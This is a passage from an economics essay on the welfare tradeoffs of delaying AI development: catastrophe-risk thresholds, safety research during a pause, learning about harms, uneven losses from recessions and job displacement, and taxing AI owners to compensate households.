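If the starting risk is 25 percent or more, the delay is worthwhile at every γ in the table, even under the less optimistic view of safety research. At 10 percent, the answer depends on both γ and the productivity of research. At 5 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if γ is 4 and research is as productive as in Gan's policy. The table includes the welfare loss from getting AI a year late but omits the services that customers lose when the company takes computing power away from them.

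If a regulator is confident that research is at least as productive as Gan's central figure, the company needs only seven and a half months of pure safety research and gives up only 4.1 percent of five-year services, again with a risk of about 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore shorten the necessary delay.

### When to take the time

Gan's model also gives the value of an extra month at any stage. If safety research lowers future danger by a fraction m a month, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of standing still with the current model, a short pause is worthwhile when

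mA > w

At the start, a month of research at the usual level prevents 0.119 units of future danger and adds 0.002 units of exposure. After about 16 months, the added exposure outweighs the danger prevented, when the existing model is dangerous and little development remains to be made safer. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a company that waits for clear signs of danger before pausing may pause too late.

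Starting a pause later can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive. When research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start a year's pause is about nine months in. A pause then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. The gain is small, so in this model the exact date matters less than avoiding the final months.

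### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

A delay could also help people find out how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks of a new technology over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up once people know more. In the published version, faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage from misuse is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more productive technology then does more harm when it goes wrong. Companies in this model adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage themselves.

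Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. Gans (2024) describes the earlier result as a precautionary motive for delay. But if harms show up only when people use AI in practice, they learn nothing by waiting. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published by Economic Policy, he concludes that society should then adopt AI faster, so that both benefits and problems appear sooner. His case is stronger when people can withdraw the technology afterwards.

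That condition separates everyday harms from catastrophes. A company can switch off a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and people can learn from its mistakes. Nobody can learn this way about an event that permanently halves consumption. Gans's argument therefore supports releasing systems early when their failures are small and reversible, but gives little support for rushing towards systems whose failures are large and irreversible.

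Learning whether an AI is dangerous is valuable only if it changes what people do. Suppose that one AI in ten will halve consumption, and that a year of study would show with certainty whether a given AI will do so. People who permanently reject a dangerous AI avoid the disaster but also lose the boom. At γ = 2, they would accept an AI even if they knew it was dangerous, because growth of 10 percent soon makes up for the loss, so the study has no value. At γ = 3, they would reject it, but the benefit is too small to justify a year's delay. The study is worth the wait only at γ = 4. A study that also showed how to remove the danger would be more valuable, and would be worth the wait at γ = 2 and 3 too.

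Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning. Their regulator faces a company that may know more than the regulator does and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society. The company can expand its technology but can't reverse the expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result. It caps how far the technology may expand in each period, and the regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. A company that stays below the cap probably wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never later want to replace.

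The proof supports a moving limit over a fixed tax or a single release date, but it does not give the level of the limit, which still depends on how likely the regulator thinks a disaster is. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that their result still holds if waiting lets people both learn about the harm and reduce it through safety research or new laws.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow an AI system's immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. Such trials could shorten a delay, provided a dangerous system behaves in the trial as it would outside.

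### Probabilities without a record

Barro's estimate of 1.7 percent a year may be imprecise, but it is based on a count of actual economic collapses. AI has never caused one, so its risk can't be estimated the same way. The absence of AI disasters so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even at a risk of 10 percent a year, there would be a 59 percent chance of five years without a disaster, and the models in those years would be weaker than the ones people worry about.

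The available figures are opinions. Besides the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, Gan cites a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 75 percent applies to 18 months of development at full speed with no new regulation, while Samotsvety's forecast covers most of a century and accounts for whatever people do to make AI safer.

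The range from 5 to 75 percent includes the levels at which the decision changes. If a disaster would halve consumption but leave the boom intact, a year's delay that removes all of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk starts above 11 percent at γ = 1, 8 percent at γ = 2 or 3 percent at γ = 4. The survey estimates are close to these limits, so small differences of opinion about the risk reverse the answer. If the disaster would also end the boom, the limits drop to between 0.7 and 1.7 percent, and every figure Gan cites is well above them.

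A person who doesn't know which estimate to believe can still use the formula. Expected utility depends only on the average probability, so someone who gives equal weight to 5 and 75 percent should act as if the risk were 40 percent. Choosing the weights is difficult because there is no record to base them on either. The formula also needs an estimate of how much a year's work would reduce the risk, and people have published even less about that than about the risk itself.

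Barro could also check his disaster probability against stock returns. Estimates of AI risk have no similar test, so the break-even is better used to ask supporters and opponents of a delay whether they think a year would remove this much risk, and why.

### Delays that add risk

In Gan's model, delay raises the risk of catastrophe whenever a company slows down and its safety research achieves nothing. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which leaves less for making models more capable. If the safety work is useless, this raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. Another proposal makes companies use older models for their research. It slows progress most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous, and raises the risk by 16.8 points.

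Stopping completely for 12 months at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if research is useless. The first model is fairly safe to live with, and when the company resumes, it has more computing power and moves through the dangerous stages faster. The benefit disappears for pauses that begin after about 13 months.

This result assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress (ζ = 1). If risk rises faster than that, the catch-up after a pause, which limits the loss of consumption, could also bring back some or all of the risk that the pause removed. A regulator could prevent this by limiting speed after the pause, but people would then wait longer for the benefits of AI.

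Keeping a finished model from the public can also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026) compares sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model or find a substitute abroad, with defenders who have to wait for a legal release. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, attackers need 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model and defenders need 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have one. Release would then help defenders more than these attackers, but it would also help unskilled criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model, and it can't be undone. Each of the paper's four release policies is best under some assumptions, so the comparison is a reason to ask who gets access during a delay, not a general case for release.

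Other dangers continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the strongest reason to hurry towards superintelligence is that it could protect people from other new technologies, such as engineered viruses and autonomous weapons. If a year without advanced AI exposes people to an extra 1 percent chance of a disaster as large as the one AI might cause, the delay has to remove about one more percentage point of AI risk to be worthwhile. The paper favors slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, so that people can take more time over AI without facing greater danger from other sources.

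Uncertainty about the rules can make a short delay longer than planned. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent when it seemed that the law might make more companies liable for faulty products. A pause with no clear end could similarly discourage investment in useful AI, and the lost progress would add to the welfare loss from the delay even if the official pause lasted only a year.

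## Losses that fall on some people and not on others

If total consumption falls by 1 percent in a recession, every household might spend 1 percent less, or one household in twenty might spend 20 percent less while the others spend the same as before. Lucas's formula gives the same result in both cases because it describes an average consumer.

Under the formula, the cost of fluctuations is ½γσ². Suppose total consumption is 1 percent above trend in good years and 1 percent below it in bad years. If everybody's consumption moves together, σ is 1 percent and the cost at γ = 1 is 0.005 percent. Now suppose the whole change falls each year on one household in twenty, chosen at random, which gains or loses 20 percent. The variance each household faces is 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.002, which is twenty times as large as before, so the cost rises to 0.1 percent. In general, concentrating a swing on a share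 s of the population multiplies its cost by 1/s. These figures and the other worked examples below are illustrative.

The factor of twenty overstates the benefit of ending recessions, because people also lose their jobs in good years and ending recessions would remove only the extra risk that recessions bring. Economists' estimates of the cost differ mainly because they disagree about how large that extra risk is and how long the losses last.

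### When the unemployed recover

*On the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell and Smith, 1999) models an economy where people lose and find jobs at random and can protect themselves only by saving. Some families are more patient than others, so wealth becomes very unequal. In the later version that Lucas reviewed, the richest 5 percent own 54 percent of wealth, close to the actual American share of 51 percent.

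Ending recessions in this model reduces the standard deviation of each person's employment risk by only 16 percent. The average gain is about 0.1 percent of consumption, twice Lucas's estimate. But unemployed people with little wealth gain 4 percent, while a large group in the middle loses. The very rich gain up to 2 percent, perhaps because people save less and interest rates rise.

Fear of unemployment makes people save more, and the extra capital eventually raises consumption. Comparing only the long-run averages of the two economies would therefore make recessions look good for people, because it leaves out most of what they gave up to build that capital.

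Ten years later, the two economists and two colleagues reached a much larger figure in *Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell, Mukoyama and colleagues, 2009). In their model, the long-term unemployed receive low benefits, and their job prospects worsen sharply in recessions. The average gain from ending recessions was as much as 1 percent of consumption, while people already in long-term unemployment gained around 30 percent. The middle class again gained much less. In related work, Mukoyama and Şahin found substantially higher costs for unskilled workers than for skilled ones.

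### When the losses last

Evidence on mass layoffs suggests that losing a job can lower a worker's earnings for years, whereas in these models earnings recover soon after the worker finds a new job. A study of experienced workers in Pennsylvania found that those who lost their jobs still earned 25 percent less than similar workers six years later.

*Job Displacement Risk and the Cost of Business Cycles* (Krebs 2005) models such losses. Each year a worker has a 4 percent chance of losing a job, in good times and bad. An experienced worker who loses a job in a recession has a lasting income loss of 33 percent, compared with 17 percent in a boom. In this model, ending recessions replaces the two possible losses with their average, 25 percent, but does not save any jobs.

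With log utility, a certain loss of 25 percent is better than an even chance of losing 17 or 33 percent by 0.0057 units of utility. Multiplying this difference by the 4 percent chance of job loss, and then by 24 because the loss is permanent (β/(1 − β) with β = 0.96), gives about 0.55 percent of consumption. Krebs's full model gives 0.57 percent for experienced workers and 0.30 percent for newer ones, who have less to lose. At γ = 2, the figure for experienced workers is 1.37 percent.

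The gap between 17 and 33 percent is the weakest part of the calibration. It relies largely on comparisons between places and industries, and Krebs calls the inference about booms and recessions tentative. Later evidence also suggests that losses are larger in recessions. In a study reported by Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that a mass layoff costs a worker about 1.5 years of earnings when unemployment is below 6 percent and twice as much when it is above 8 percent.

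Storesletten, Telmer and Yaron assumed in *The Welfare Cost of Business Cycles Revisited* (2000) that lasting changes in people's incomes become more widely spread in recessions. According to Lucas's review, the average gain from removing all aggregate shocks rises from 0.6 percent at γ = 2 to 2.5 percent at γ = 4. Krebs objects that they relied on early estimates of how much the spread widens, which they later revised heavily.

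More recent work examines the shape of the distribution of income changes as well as its spread. Busch and Ludwig (2024), in *Higher-Order Income Risk over the Business Cycle*, found that large lasting losses become more common relative to large gains in recessions. In earlier slides, they reported that allowing for this slightly lowers the welfare cost of fluctuations when risk aversion is 1 but raises it substantially when risk aversion is 4. *Asymmetric Business Cycle Risk and Social Insurance* estimates that households would give up 4.6 percent of their consumption to remove this cyclical change in risk, even after taxes and benefits soften it.

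| Model | How recessions hurt individuals | Gain from ending them |
|---|---|---|
| Krusell and Smith, later version | More unemployment | 0.1% on average |
| Krusell and colleagues | More long-term unemployment on low benefits | up to 1% on average |
| Krebs | Deeper lasting pay cuts after job loss | 0.3–0.6% at γ = 1 |
| Storesletten, Telmer and Yaron | Wider spread of lasting income changes | 0.6% at γ = 2, 2.5% at γ = 4 |

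Krebs's account seems the most convincing of these, because it assumes modest risk aversion and other researchers have found the pattern it depends on. It puts the welfare cost of recessions at about ten times Lucas's estimate. That is still far below Barro's figure for disasters, but Barro, like Lucas, uses an average consumer, so his figure also leaves out losses that fall on some people and not on others.

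### What insurance does

How much a recession hurts people also depends on their savings and benefits. *On the Distribution of the Welfare Losses of Large Recessions* (Krueger, Mitman and Perri, 2016) estimates the loss from living through a downturn like the Great Recession instead of normal times. The average loss is 2.2 percent of lifetime consumption. For people who lose their jobs, it ranges from 2 percent for the wealthiest to 5 percent for those with little wealth. These estimates assume the downturn has already begun, so they don't measure the value of ending all recessions.

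Cutting unemployment benefits from 50 to 10 percent of earnings raises the 5 percent figure to about 8 percent. If the cut is a surprise, so nobody has saved for it, the share of households that lose more than 3 percent of lifetime consumption rises from about 2 to 7.5 percent.

People also save less when more generous benefits make them feel protected. This leaves the economy with less capital, and Krueger and colleagues find that workers who keep their jobs end up worse off.

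### When many people lose their jobs at once

A fast AI transition could resemble a recession if many people had to look for work at the same time. Suppose one worker in twenty loses a job to AI, and their lasting losses match Krebs's figure for recessions (33 percent) instead of his figure for booms (17 percent). Under log utility, the extra harm is 0.05 × ln(0.83/0.67), which is equivalent to everybody losing about 1.1 percent of their consumption forever. Delaying a one-time doubling of consumption by a year is equivalent to losing 1.4 percent.

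This is an argument for a slower transition rather than a later one. If AI arrives a year late and then spreads just as fast, just as many people will be looking for work at the same time. A delay would help them only if it gave them time to retrain or gave governments time to prepare.

### Why a household might want to stop AI

Some people could lose even if total consumption rose greatly. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden jump in AI that makes the economy richer but may shift consumption from an ordinary household to the owners of private AI companies. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve, but an AI system wrote most of the paper from his outline. He warns in the preface that the result described here is wrong as written unless one excludes the risk of extinction, so the calculations below exclude it.

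In Chen's example, the household starts with 70 percent of total consumption. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a jump that raises the total by half. If the jump happens, there is a 70 percent chance that the household gets all of the consumption, 2.1 times what it had before, and a 30 percent chance that its share halves and its consumption falls by 25 percent. The household can prevent the jump by giving up 1 percent of its consumption forever. At γ = 10 it chooses to prevent the jump, even though the jump would raise total consumption by half.

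Chen calls AI development efficient here because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, though the definition does not require them to do so.

Whether the household wants to stop AI depends heavily on γ and on the size of the jump. Chen also considers a larger jump, in which total consumption rises tenfold but an unlucky household's consumption halves. The table shows the certain change in consumption that would be as good or as bad for the household as the jump, still assuming a 70 percent chance of a good outcome.

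| γ | Total rises by half | Total rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% gain | more than 400% gain |
| 2 | 38% gain | 54% gain |
| 4 | 9% gain | 25% loss |
| 10 | 14% loss | 43% loss |

With the smaller jump, paying 1 percent of consumption forever to stop AI is worthwhile only if γ is about 9 or more, far above Barro's value of 4. Even at γ = 10, the household would pay no more than about 1.2 percent. With the larger jump, a household with γ = 4 would pay up to 3.7 percent.

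The assumptions behind the good outcome are odd, because they leave the owners of AI companies with no consumption. The example also lets one household stop AI everywhere at a low price. It is best read as an explanation of why people might reasonably oppose a technology that raises total income, not as a forecast that they will.

### Buying protection in advance

Chen argues that if the household could buy shares in private AI companies, it could keep its 70 percent of consumption whatever happened. It would then gain 50 percent from the smaller jump and have no reason to stop AI. But the calculation leaves out what the owners would charge for this protection. Some of the companies that will displace workers also don't exist yet, so nobody can buy their shares.

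Listed AI stocks offer partial protection because their dividends grow when AI advances. If γ = 4, the smaller jump has a 1 percent yearly chance, and no good outcome is possible, AI stocks in the model have twice the price-dividend ratio of other stocks. High prices for AI stocks could reflect demand for this protection, but they could also reflect optimism about profits.

Many households couldn't afford this protection even if the market sold it. In the data that Krueger and colleagues use, from just before the Great Recession, the poorest 40 percent of working-age American households owned almost no wealth. Households like these are the least able to bear a loss or insure against it, so they would have to rely on the government.

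### Taxing the winners

Chen's government taxes the AI owners' consumption at a rate τ and gives the money to the household. Some of the money goes to waste, and the wasted share, δτ, rises with the tax rate. The household receives

τ(1 − δτ) × the owners' consumption

With δ at 0.5, a tax of about 20 percent is enough to make up for the household's loss in the smaller jump. In the larger jump, about 4 percent is enough because the owners have much more. Even with δ at 0.9, a 30 percent tax after the larger jump leaves the household with 3.5 times its original consumption.

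In the formula, a bigger boom therefore makes compensation cheaper. The formula assumes that the tax doesn't discourage investment or drive the owners abroad. It also assumes that the government will still be able and willing to tax them once they are very rich. A household that doubts this has the same reason to stop AI as one with no promise of compensation. Chen suggests designing the transfers before the jump happens, which would help only if later governments kept to the plan.

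Lucas thought that models with unequal households would be most useful for comparing policies that make shocks smaller with policies that share their effects more evenly. Slowing AI would make the shock smaller, while taxing AI's owners and transferring the money to displaced workers would share its effects. If the transfers are reliable, displacement is a much weaker reason for delay.

### Who waits during a delay

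Delay can also harm the people transfers are meant to protect. A year's delay is especially harmful if most of AI's benefits would go to the poor, because an extra dollar is worth more to them.

In a ten-person example, nine people each consume $10,000 a year and one consumes $100,000. AI raises their total consumption by half, from $190,000 to $285,000, and all incomes otherwise grow at 2 percent a year. The table gives the cost of a one-year delay as a percentage of everybody's consumption at every date on the delayed path. It uses a ρ of 2 percent and counts each person's utility equally.

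| Who receives the extra $95,000 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody gains 50 percent | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| The nine poorer people gain all of it | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| The rich person gains all of it | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| The nine lose a quarter and the rich person gains the rest | delay is worth 0.4% | delay is worth 1.0% |

A calculation with one average consumer would give the first row in every case. Lucas's method, which adds up each person's compensation in dollars, would also treat the four cases alike, because the total gain is always $95,000 a year. If the calculation uses people's utilities instead, speed is better in the first three cases and delay is better in the last.

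In the last case, never having AI would be better still, unless the rich person compensates the others. Compensation would cost $22,500 a year out of a gain of $117,500. The case for delay therefore depends on whether a year's delay makes such compensation more likely.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everybody gains equally if AI arrives now, and a 50 percent chance that the poorer people lose a quarter. Under log utility, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the equal outcome by at least 0.4 percentage points. If that chance is already 90 percent, the delay must add 1.2 points. The required increase never exceeds about 2 points, however large the boom, as long as the bad outcome is worse on average than having no AI. The required increases are small because the division of the gains is permanent in this example, while the delay lasts only a year.

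These thresholds are much lower than most of the reductions in catastrophic risk needed to justify a year's delay for the average consumer. But a government can pass a tax law while AI development continues, so supporters of a delay need to explain why the law would be more likely to pass if AI came later. A delay could also make a fair division less likely, for example if it gave a few companies time to secure their lead.

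National transfers would also miss many of the people with the most to gain from AI. A country that taxes its AI companies will probably spend most of the money on its own citizens. If AI would bring cheap medical advice or teaching to poor people abroad, a delay makes them wait for it, and they may receive none of the compensation that the delay was meant to give governments time to arrange.
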